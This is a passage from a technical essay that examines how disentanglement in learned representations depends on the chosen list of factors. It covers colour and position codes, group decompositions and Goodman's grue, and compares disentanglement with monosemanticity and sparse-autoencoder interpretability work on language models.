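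The orthogonality appears only after whitening, a linear transformation that gives the output vectors equal variance in all directions. The cosines were also close to 0 when the researchers randomly reassigned the vectors among words, because a parent's word list contains its child's list, and averages over nested lists of random vectors are automatically orthogonal in this sense. To remove this effect, they estimated each concept from a separate random sample of 70 per cent of its words. The cosines for the real vectors stayed close to 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2.

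*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* disputes the significance of these findings. It reports the same orthogonality for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, for meaningless categories of random words, and for output vectors that had never been trained. One of its examples has six perpendicular word vectors, a to f. Call the first three "bleggs" and a alone a "lant". If a concept's vector is the average of its words, then the blegg vector is perpendicular to the difference between lant and blegg, although both categories are invented. (The critique uses sums instead of averages, for which this product is not zero.)

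The critique is right that near-orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence by itself. It is less convincing as an explanation of the test with separate samples, which the shuffled vectors failed. That test probably worked because real mammal words share a component, so different samples of them give similar concept vectors.

Such a component need not come from a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the fact that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often in text. In their fitted model, each extra step between two words in the WordNet tree reduces a measure of co-occurrence by about 71 per cent. Vectors built from this rule alone reproduced Park and colleagues' result, though the angles were only close to 90 degrees. The rule also predicts that the directions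 with the most variance separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and that directions with less variance separate finer ones, such as birds and fish. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in simple word vectors and in Gemma-2B.

Park and colleagues studied only the final layer. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) supports the geometry across layers, with an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child and about 0 between the parent and the child's refinement. The refinements of two siblings pointed partly away from each other, with a cosine of about −0.30. Park and colleagues also required each concept to correspond to single tokens, the units of text a model reads. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses this limit. It learns linear maps from a narrower concept to a broader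 one, such as from "Tokyo" to "Japan". These maps can exist without orthogonality, so they are evidence only for linear structure.

The pattern therefore seems real but approximate, and the statistics of text may cause it. If it is used to define separate factors, the result depends on how one scales the space, which is a weakness of every definition based on angles.

### Levels of description

If a picture shows a beagle, it also shows a dog and an animal. Counting all three as separate factors would break modularity, because "dog" cannot change to "cat" while "beagle" stays fixed. Suppose that beagles, poodles, Siamese cats and Persian cats are equally common. The breed then contains 2 bits of information, 1 of which is the species. Species and breed therefore describe the same fact at two levels of detail, and once the species is known, the breed adds only 1 bit.

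A single coordinate could store the breed for both species, but beagles would then have to share a value with either Siamese or Persian cats, and neither choice is better. Separate coordinates for dogs and cats avoid this choice. Park and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for the features that interpretability researchers extract from language models, with one direction for "animal" and others for what distinguishes mammals or birds from animals in general.

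Objects and their parts raise a different problem. Suppose a cartoon face has eyes at horizontal positions 3 and 5. We can describe them by these two positions or by their centre, 4, and the gap between them, 2. Moving the whole face changes both positions and the centre, but not the gap. Moving one eye changes its position, the centre and the gap, but not the other eye's position. As with the mixing code, each description is entangled relative to the other. The description by centre and gap is more convenient if faces usually move as a whole, but both descriptions contain the same information.

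Texture is easier to separate from the object, because one can paint stripes on a horse. But some textures are conditional on the object's material. A glass table, for example, has no wood grain.

*Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) treats levels of abstraction as independent sets of latent variables, each containing only what the others leave out. It uses depth in the network as a rough guide to the level of abstraction. Assuming independence makes sense for the midpoint between the eyes and the distance between them, which can vary separately, but not for dog breed, because a variable that exists only for dogs cannot be independent of whether there is a dog.

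## Who decides what the factors are

The two descriptions of a cartoon face's eyes, the two sets of axes for position and the two codes for a child's height have something in common: a code that is perfect for one description is entangled for the other. Such cases support a general argument:

1. Most definitions of disentanglement judge a code against a list of factors.
2. The same data can come from different lists.
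3. The data alone do not determine which list is right.
4. A code is therefore disentangled only relative to a list that someone or something has chosen.

The stricter definitions all start from a list of factors or from something that serves the same purpose, such as a set of transformations or experiments. Only a few weaker definitions do without one. The weakest that Zhang and Sugiyama consider requires only that an encoder's output have several components, and raw pixels already meet that requirement. Statistical independence also needs no list, but rotated codes can satisfy it.

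### Two lists for colour and two for position

A colour on a screen is a mixture of red, green and blue light, each with a strength from 0 to 1. One can also describe it by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), saturation and brightness. In a common version, brightness is the largest of the three strengths, and saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest, divided by the largest.

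| Colour | Red, green, blue | Hue, saturation, brightness |
|---|---|---|
| An orange | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 20°, 0.75, 0.8 |
| The same, half as bright | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 20°, 0.75, 0.4 |
| The first orange with more blue | 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 | 330°, 0.5, 0.8 |

Dimming the orange changes only its brightness in the list of hue, saturation and brightness, but it changes all three of the red, green and blue values. Adding blue changes only the blue value in the list of red, green and blue, but it changes two of the hue, saturation and brightness values. A code that copies red, green and blue is therefore modular if those are the factors, and entangled if the factors are hue, saturation and brightness. The reverse is true of a code that copies hue, saturation and brightness.

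Position works the same way. A ball 3 units to the right of the centre and 4 units above it is at distance 5, at an angle of 53 degrees. Sliding it one unit to the right changes the distance to 5.7 and the angle to 45 degrees. Doubling the original distance instead, at the same angle, moves the ball to (6, 8), which changes both Cartesian coordinates.

Statistics need not favour either list. If red, green and blue are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then hue, saturation and brightness are independent too. Brightness is the largest of the three colour values, and the other two are uniformly distributed between zero and that value. Saturation depends only on the ratios between the values, so it gives no information about brightness. The middle value is uniformly distributed between the smallest and the largest, so every hue is equally likely at any saturation and brightness. Both lists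 therefore have a total correlation of zero, and both allow every combination of values. Similarly, if a ball's horizontal and vertical offsets are independent standard Gaussians, its distance and direction are independent. This distribution has no boundary that could favour one description of position, as the shape of a sports field could.

Zhang and Sugiyama assume that different settings of the factors never give the same image, which excludes some lists of factors. If the data included greys, the assumption would rule out hue, because changing the hue setting of a grey doesn't change the image. Without greys, both lists for colour satisfy the assumption.

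The second premise is very easy to satisfy. For any code that loses no information, one can call its numbers the factors and its decoder the process that made the images, and the code is then perfect relative to those factors. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) comes close to making this a definition. It allows for several plausible generative processes behind one dataset (shape, colour and position, say, or shape, hue, saturation and two coordinates), each with independent factors, and counts a model as disentangled if it inverts any one of them. Allowing several is more candid than assuming a single true list, but the definition then depends mostly on the word "plausible", because without it the rotated Gaussian code would qualify.

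The choice of factors can greatly change a disentanglement score. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a study of motion perception, reports latent variables that looked highly entangled when scored against velocities in Cartesian coordinates, at about 0.38. The same variables scored about 0.81 against those velocities in polar coordinates, because they encoded the speed of self-motion but not its direction.

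### What a model adds to the data

Trained models often do settle on particular factors, which could be an objection to the third premise. *Disentangling Action Sequences* (2020) tested this with images of a rectangle in different positions. The positions followed a Cartesian grid in one dataset and polar coordinates in another, and in a third the images were turned by 45 degrees. In all three cases, the learned directions ran along the rectangle's long side and at right angles to it. These directions came from the rectangle's appearance rather than the coordinates in the labels.

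Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, trace such preferences to the way a VAE compares images. Training penalises differences between pixels, so images with similar pixels get nearby codes. In standard datasets, a small change in a factor usually changes the image a little, so the order of the codes happens to match the labels. To break this match, they made images of three coloured squares, each 8 pixels wide, that move in steps of 8 pixels. A square's positions then never overlap, so neighbouring positions differ by as many pixels as distant ones. Disentanglement scores were extremely low, even for a method that trains on pairs of related images.

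They then added a second comparison to the training objective, between blurred copies of the images. Blurring makes nearby positions look similar again. Scores rose sharply, although the images and the list of factors stayed the same. This is good evidence for the third premise, because the data favoured these factors only in combination with a particular way of comparing images.

In the usual benchmarks, the "ground truth" consists of the settings of a rendering program. Higgins and colleagues say that the generative process for the grid world is their graphics engine. Michlo and colleagues point out that a dataset's builder may store colour as red–green–blue values, as hue–saturation–brightness values or as categories, and may split or merge factors. They add that the literature largely ignores this choice.

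### More than one way to split a group

The symmetry definition replaces the list of factors with a split of a group of transformations, but someone still has to choose the split, because a group can often be split in several ways.

Take a grid world with three columns and three hues, both of which wrap around. Let R be a step right and C a step along the colour wheel. There are nine transformations, and the obvious split separates moves from colour changes. Now let D be RC, which steps right and repaints at once. Doing D three times changes nothing, so "do nothing", D and D² also form a cyclic group of order 3. The table combines it with the moves:

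| | Do nothing | R | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | nothing | R | R² |
| D | RC | R²C | C |
| D² | R²C² | C² | RC² |

Each of the nine transformations appears exactly once, and R and D commute. The group is therefore a direct product of moves and diagonal steps, just as it is a direct product of moves and colour changes. The same construction works whenever the number of columns equals the number of hues.

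Relative to the new split, the code that copies column and hue is entangled, because D changes both of its numbers. The code (p₁ − h, h), where −1 counts as 2 and −2 as 1, is disentangled. An object in column 2 with hue 1 has the code (1, 1). R takes it to column 0, with the code (2, 1), and D takes it to column 0 and hue 2, with the code (1, 2). R is the same in both splits, but the number that corresponds to it has changed from the column to the column minus the hue. A factor therefore depends on the other operations in the list as well as its own.

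A single cyclic group can also split into factors. For example, a colour wheel with red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta in that order has a cyclic group of six rotations. Rotating by three steps swaps each colour with its opposite and generates a subgroup of order 2. Rotating by two steps takes red to green to blue and back to red, does the same for yellow, cyan and magenta, and generates a subgroup of order 3. Every rotation combines one from each subgroup, so hue splits into two factors, which are the pair of opposites a colour belongs to and whether it is one of red, green and blue.

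Higgins and colleagues illustrate this possibility with N = 4, but the cyclic group of order 4 does not decompose. A split would need two subgroups of order 2, and this group has only one, generated by moving two steps around the four colours. Moving one or three steps takes four repetitions to get back to the start. Higgins and colleagues also say that a cyclic group may decompose whenever N is not prime, but N must be a product of two numbers above 1 that have no common factor other than 1. This is true of 6, 10 and 12, but not of 4, 8 or 9. The error does little harm to their argument, because N = 6 would have worked as the example.

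"Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations" concedes that a symmetry group may split into parts that mix position with colour. But it argues that the structure of the world dictates a "natural" decomposition, which agents can discover by acting and noticing what stays the same. It leaves how agents would do this to future work, and its definition takes a useful split as given.

Noticing what stays the same may not be enough. Repainting leaves the column unchanged, and D leaves the column minus the hue unchanged, so an agent looking for invariants would find one for either operation. To dismiss the second invariant, it would already have to treat column and hue as real properties and their difference as contrived.

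### Grue and the ugly duckling

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in the 1950s, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. For some fixed future time t, an object is "grue" if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t. One could object that grue is a compound of colour and time, but someone brought up on grue and bleen could say the same of green, which they would define as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Similarly, we define the mismatch in the collection of bananas and strawberries from shape and colour, but one could start from shape and mismatch and define colour as the compound.

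Satosi Watanabe made a similar point about resemblance with his ugly duckling theorem. Suppose one white swan hatched first, and another white swan and a grey duckling hatched later. The swans are both white, but the first swan and the duckling also share a property, since each is white if and only if it hatched first. If every possible group of birds counts as a property, any two of the three birds share exactly two properties, that of belonging to their pair and that of belonging to all three. Goodman (1972) calculates in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that any two of n objects share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. By this count, a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Watanabe later proved a general theorem that covers both the duckling and grue in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986).

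Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls the conclusion that all things are equally similar absurd and argues that we should weight properties by how natural or important they are. A list of factors does this crudely, giving full weight to colour and none to "white if and only if it hatched first". Goodman had considered importance and thought it too unstable to help. For example, a spectator at an airport may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about where it is going.

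Goodman also compared similarity to motion, which makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. The comparison fits disentanglement fairly well, with the list of factors as the frame of reference. Once someone has chosen the list, whether a code separates those factors is a matter of fact, and people who use the same list should get the same answer.

### Where a list could come from

Something other than the images has to supply the list, and researchers have suggested several sources.

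One criterion for choosing the factors is what an agent can do. If a lamp has sliders for red, green and blue light, those are the factors for its owner. If another lamp produces the same colours with a colour wheel, a saturation knob and a dimmer, the factors for its owner are hue, saturation and brightness. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* suggests this kind of criterion for the brain. An animal that steers itself chooses a direction and a speed, not two grid coordinates, so polar coordinates may suit its brain better. Action-induced representations apply the idea to experiments. An agent can find such factors by trial, without labels from a programmer, but the factors then vary with the agent's body and tools. For a robot that can move freely but can only spray paint while driving to the right, moving right while repainting is a basic operation, and repainting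 on the spot takes two steps.

Another source is stability across environments. Bengio and colleagues expected that separating the explanatory sources would make a representation more robust to the variations in natural data. Conversely, one could prefer the list whose parts are least disturbed when conditions change. This allows evidence to count against a list. If emeralds first examined after t turn out to be green, the share of green emeralds has stayed the same and the share of grue ones has fallen from all to none. Before t, however, there is no such evidence. Different changes can also favour different lists. Dimming the lights in a room changes the distribution of brightness and leaves hue and saturation alone, but it changes red, green and blue together. Using a camera with a weaker blue sensor changes only blue in the red, green and blue list, but it changes both hue and saturation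 in the other. Stability can therefore rank lists only against a given range of changes, and someone has to decide which changes matter.

A third possibility is that the task determines the factors. Almudévar and Ortega count something as a factor if it directly influences the outcome of interest, and as a nuisance otherwise. A shadow is a nuisance when sorting fruit but a factor when estimating the time of day. Higgins and colleagues likewise allow a code to be entangled relative to a split into columns, rows and colours but disentangled relative to a coarser split into position and colour. They see this as an advantage because tasks differ in the detail they need. Finding a forest, for example, doesn't require representing each tree.

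A task gives a clear reason to prefer one list of factors, but different tasks can favor incompatible lists. Whether a robot arm can reach a ball depends only on the ball's distance from the arm, and whether the ball has crossed a vertical line depends only on its horizontal position. No list can include both as factors that vary freely, because the distance is never smaller than the horizontal offset. Relying on tasks also conflicts somewhat with the original reason for disentangling, which was that one seldom knows the tasks in advance.

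That leaves human judgement, which probably decides most cases in practice. *SCAN* (2017) had trouble getting a β-VAE to separate the colours of walls, floors and objects in a simulated room, so it converted the images from red–green–blue to hue–saturation–brightness values before training, on the grounds that hue is closer to people's intuitive idea of colour. Goodman answered grue in a similar way, by arguing that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it far more often in past predictions. Michlo and colleagues call the ground-truth factors "ultimately subjective" and suspect that future methods will need general knowledge of the world to find the ones people want.

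If the goal is a representation that people can read, their judgement is the right standard for choosing the factors, although it can vary with training and purpose. It is a poor standard if the goal is discovery. Bengio valued latent variables without a preset meaning because they let a machine find structure that nobody had specified. If the list of factors is limited to concepts people already have, a model that found a better description of the data would get a low score for it.

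## Disentanglement compared with monosemanticity

A large language model has almost certainly learned structure that nobody specified in advance. Interpretability researchers try to identify that structure by looking for units in the trained network that each respond to only one concept. Such units are called monosemantic, while units that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. Monosemanticity overlaps with modularity as a goal, but the two rest on different assumptions about how many things there are to separate, and a code can achieve either without the other.

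### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic units are common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One explanation for such neurons is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied in very small networks. They call a property of the input that a network represents a feature, and assume that each feature has a direction in the space of the network's activations. If feature i has strength yᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activations are

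z = y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ + … + yₙwₙ

A network with more features than dimensions cannot make all the feature directions perpendicular, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference matters less when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two of them rarely occur together. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and left out the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

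A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a second network, trained on the activations z of the first, with an encoder and a decoder:

cᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·z + bᵢ),  ẑ = b + Σ cᵢdᵢ

The encoder gives each learned feature a strength cᵢ, which is zero for most inputs. The decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ, weighted by these strengths, to reconstruct the activations z as ẑ. The list of directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ cᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which penalises reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used up to 34 million for a layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active at a time on average.

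Templeton and colleagues see dictionary learning as part of the wider literature on disentanglement, but note that work on disentanglement generally assumes no more factors than the representation has dimensions, while dictionary learning assumes more. This contrast holds for the network's activations, which have fewer dimensions than features, but not for the dictionary's output. That output, the list of strengths cᵢ, is meant to have an entry for every feature, just like the codes in the older literature.

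### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest case with a triangle shows what this does to the definitions. Let three features have directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Elhage and colleagues give this as the best arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features. If at most one feature is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1, all three can be read back exactly by computing wᵢ·z for each direction and replacing negative results with zero. For example, if only the first is active, at 0.8, then z = (0.8, 0) and the three products are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, so the readout is (0.8, 0, 0). The readout is exact because the interference is always negative here, and replacing negative results with zero removes all of it.

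Yet neither neuron is monosemantic, if a negative value counts as a response. The first neuron equals y₁ − 0.5y₂ − 0.5y₃, so it responds to all three features. The second neuron responds to y₂ and y₃. Rotating the axes does not help, because a plane has only two independent directions and there are three features.

The table compares the two-number code z with the three-number readout.

| Requirement | Two numbers | Three numbers |
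|---|---|---|
| Independent components | no | no |
| Modularity | no | yes |
| Compactness | no | yes |
| Explicitness, by any function | yes | yes |
| Explicitness, by a linear map | no | yes |
| Symmetry, with a subspace for each factor | no | yes |
| Symmetry, with an operation for each factor | yes | yes |
| Recovery of the true variables | no | yes |
| Setting one factor changes one part only | no | yes |
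| Factorised support | no | no |

The code fails the symmetry definition if the transformations stretch or shrink one feature at a time. The second and third feature directions span the plane, so a matrix that leaves both unchanged leaves the whole plane unchanged and cannot stretch only the first feature. A nonlinear rule can, so the looser definition of Bouchacourt and colleagues accepts the code. The code also partly fails linear explicitness, for the same geometric reason. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, with all strengths equally likely, a linear regression explains 69 per cent of a feature's variance.

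The three-number readout recovers the features exactly but still fails two tests, independence and factorised support. The features exclude one another, so if one is active the other two must be inactive, and most combinations never occur. The readout depends on this exclusivity. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0.4, it gives (0.6, 0, 0) and misses the second feature. A different readout could still recover both by multiplying the three products by ⅔ and subtracting the smallest result from each, which gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0. But if all three features are equally strong, z is (0, 0), the same as when none is present, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

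The sparsity penalty also selects the dictionary. Four directions, up, down, left and right, could reconstruct every code in this example with zero error, just as the true features do. But representing the second feature at full strength would then take 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37, compared with 1 using the true dictionary. Only the penalty on total strength favours the true features.

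### The goals criterion by criterion

Of the three usual criteria for disentanglement, modularity is the closest to monosemanticity. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines monosemanticity by dividing all inputs into concepts that do not overlap and counting a neuron as monosemantic if only inputs from one concept activate it. This definition is awkward for factors because a red heart would belong to both "red" and "heart", so the same division could not include both as concepts.

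Even without that restriction, a unit can be modular but not monosemantic. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3 for arrow, heart and crescent. It is modular because shape is the only factor that can change its value, but it is not monosemantic because three different concepts switch it on.

Monosemanticity does not require compactness. Suppose a dictionary describes the figure's position p₁ with ten features, one for each tenth of the width, and hue with ten more features of the same kind. Each feature has a clear meaning, such as "in the third tenth from the left", and depends on one factor, so the dictionary is monosemantic. But position is spread over ten features instead of having a single coordinate, so Eastwood and Williams's completeness score, with equal weights, is only 0.23. A linear map still recovers 99 per cent of the variance in position.

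Monosemanticity also doesn't require independence. Exactly one of the ten position features is active at any time, so they have a total correlation of 1.37 bits, even though they describe a single factor. It is therefore odd that Yan and colleagues use decorrelation as a proxy for monosemanticity. They justify it with a linear model of independent features, in which monosemantic neurons would be uncorrelated. But uncorrelated neurons aren't necessarily monosemantic, because the components of the mixing code can be uncorrelated too.

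Sparsity, which the older definitions hardly mention, replaces independence. Position and hue always have some value, while a feature such as "the text is in Korean" is nearly always absent. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the older programme may have gone wrong by often assuming that a few important variables explain the data, when there may instead be a great many rare ones that matter only together. Sparse features also easily represent conditional factors, since a feature for "beagle" is zero for a cat.

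Explicitness has a partial counterpart in monosemanticity. A unit that never switches on would trivially satisfy the definition of Yan and colleagues, much as a constant code is modular. Bricken and colleagues avoid this by judging the dictionary of features as a whole. People should be able to interpret when each feature is active and how it affects later computation, and the features together should account for much of what the layer does. That last condition concerns the network's behaviour rather than the true factors of the data, so even a perfect dictionary will leave out hue if the network doesn't use it.

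The terminology no longer reflects these differences. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines disentanglement as the process of converting a polysemantic signal into a monosemantic component. The word once described a property of a code, usually one that a model learned from raw data, but here it describes something researchers do to a network after training. The dictionary with ten position features is disentangled in this new sense, but it is far from Eastwood and Williams's ideal of a code that copies the factors.

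### Whether "one concept" is clearer than "one factor"

Elhage and colleagues are frank about the difficulty of defining a feature, and consider three possibilities:

1. A feature is any function of the input. This is too broad, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of them.
2. A feature is a property that people can understand. This is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might discover a chemical structure that nobody understands yet.
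3. A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

They prefer the third, though they admit that it is slightly circular, and they advise against settling on a definition too early. They object to the first because of the same mixing code problem. The third resembles the definition by recovery, except that the true list comes from large networks rather than a rendering program. But their own results suggest that even very large networks may keep many features in superposition, so in practice the test cannot identify those features.

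Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show that training can favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition, but it also illustrates the problem with "one concept". A network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, that never occur together. Each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word with certainty and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

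Whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on whether people have a word that covers A and B but not C or D. If A and B are Korean text and web requests, the neuron is clearly polysemantic. If they are poodles and beagles, it has one meaning, "dog". The network and its training would be the same in both cases. "Concept" is therefore relative to a vocabulary, just as "factor" is relative to a list.

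"One factor" seems better defined than "one concept" once the factors have been listed, because researchers can then test modularity directly. To check for a single concept, a person or another language model usually looks at the inputs that activate a unit and decides whether they belong together. Monosemanticity has the practical advantage that one can judge a single unit without listing everything else the network might represent. Templeton and colleagues accept that it "isn't really clear" what the ground truth would be, and describe their training objective as a proxy for interpretability.

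### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries add new concepts and also divide existing ones. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three. One responded more strongly to letters, another responded more strongly to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. They call this feature splitting, and they conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of very specific features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. Features can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the refinement doesn't form a neat tree.

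All of these base64 features are monosemantic, so splitting is a failure only by the standard of compactness. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this by applying the scores of Eastwood and colleagues to sparse autoencoders, using sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Every type of autoencoder scored high on modularity, informativeness and ease of reading, but low on compactness. A classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy on a concept stopped improving. *A is for Absorption* (2024) similarly counts a feature as split if a classifier improves sharply when it may use one more unit. The second unit made a clear difference for words that begin with L but almost none for words that begin with N.

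Absorption is related to splitting but more harmful. A network might represent "begins with L" and "lion" along perpendicular directions, both at strength 1 when the word is "lion". A dictionary with a feature for each direction has a sparsity penalty of 2 for that word. If the dictionary instead replaced its "lion" feature with one that points halfway between the two directions, it could rebuild the same activations with a penalty of 1.41, but the "begins with L" feature would no longer activate for "lion". *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders.

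The feature is monosemantic by the definition of Yan and colleagues, because every word that activates it begins with L. But it is not modular, because replacing "lamp" with "lion" switches it off even though the first letter has not changed. This seems to be a weakness of judging a unit by what activates it, since someone who used the feature to detect words beginning with L would get no false positives but would miss "lion".

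When Mueller and colleagues changed the activation of the best single feature for a concept, the network's output often shifted on several concepts, even though the feature had predicted only one. The effects of two features hardly interacted, so features can act independently of each other even when each affects more than its own concept. Eastwood and colleagues' scores cannot detect these wider effects, because they measure what a code predicts, not the effects of changing it.

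### Features that need several dimensions

Sparse autoencoders represent each feature as one direction with a strength, which suits a property that is absent or present to some degree, but not a circular factor. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes that some features are irreducibly multi-dimensional, and reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months, around a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as counting forward from Monday. If a definition gives each factor its own subspace, the circle can count as one part, but a dictionary of single directions has to split it across several directions.

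Whether that is a mistake depends on whether points between the days mean anything. The 2024 paper reported that the circles represent time continuously, which would give a point between Monday and Tuesday a meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and found seven separate states. When they moved an activation round the circle in equal steps, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Mentioning an hour shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the representation partway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but an equally large move out of the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary text also clustered at the seven days.

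Seven states in a plane closely resemble the three features at 120 degrees. If the days lie evenly round the circle at full strength, a readout can separate them by subtracting a threshold of 0.62 from each product before rectifying. One can therefore describe the plane as a single circular factor or as seven features in superposition. The new evidence favours the second description of what the model represents, at least for weekdays. The circle is still relevant because the order of the days matters when the model counts forward, and a list of seven unrelated features leaves that order out.

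### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Unlike a recovery theorem, monosemanticity does not guarantee that two models that fit the same data will have matching features. One dictionary might divide position into tenths starting at the left edge, and another might shift every boundary by half a tenth. Almost none of their features would match, even though all of them would be monosemantic.

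In practice, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, according to a result by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens of text. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Yet reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features rather than one workable set.

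Ghosh and colleagues also prove that matching features will emerge with enough data if, among other conditions, the best possible dictionary is unique up to order. This uniqueness condition is an identifiability assumption of the kind that recovery theorems require, and it may hold for some features but not others. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features carry little information and lie in subspaces that do recur from run to run. This suggests that the subspace is the same across runs but the axes within it differ, as happens with the position of a ball on a field. Such runs could count as equivalent under a definition that requires only separate subspaces, but not under an inventory of single features.

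### Two measures of monosemanticity

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) note that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure monosemanticity. Their own score and one from the previous year are based on quite different interpretations of the term.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that a neuron may respond to several concepts and still count as monosemantic, provided that it responds to each at a different level. With k labelled concepts, they compare the neuron's distribution of activations for each concept:

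D = √( JSD / log₂ k )

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the entropy of the pooled activations minus the average entropy within each concept. It is 0 if the k concepts have identical distributions and log₂ k if the distributions never overlap.

When the concepts are equally common, JSD equals the mutual information between concept and activation. The score therefore measures how well the neuron's value distinguishes the concepts, which is closer to explicitness than to modularity. The coordinate with the values 1, 2 and 3 for the three shapes scores a perfect 1. A unit that fires only for hearts would score 0.76 by the formula if its zeros count as activations, although Fereidouni and colleagues add a rule that gives 1 to any neuron active for a single concept. A neuron that stores side and colour together, as side + 2 × colour, is polysemantic in the usual sense, yet it scores 1 both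 when the labels are left and right and when they are blue and red.

Filus and Pokuciński use no labels and describe each image by the set of dictionary units that are active for it. To score a unit, they take pairs of images that activate it and divide the number of active units the two images share by the number active in either. If one image activates units for wings, beak, feathers and sky, and another activates units for wings, beak, feathers and sea, the pair scores 3/5. The average over many pairs is the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, named after the psychologist whose theory of similarity inspired it. The idea is that a genuine concept appears in a typical context, as wings appear with beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic unit is active for images with little in common. One low-scoring unit in their tests responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food.

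This lowers the scores of units that represent independently varying factors. Suppose that figures have three hues, three shapes and three positions, all equally common and independent, and that a dictionary has one unit for each of the nine values. The unit for "red" fires for every red figure and nothing else, but its expected score is only 0.42 because red figures share little apart from being red. A unit that fired only for red hearts on the left would score 1. The measure gives higher scores to units for specific combinations than to units for separate properties, which is nearly the opposite of what Bengio and his colleagues wanted from a disentangled code.
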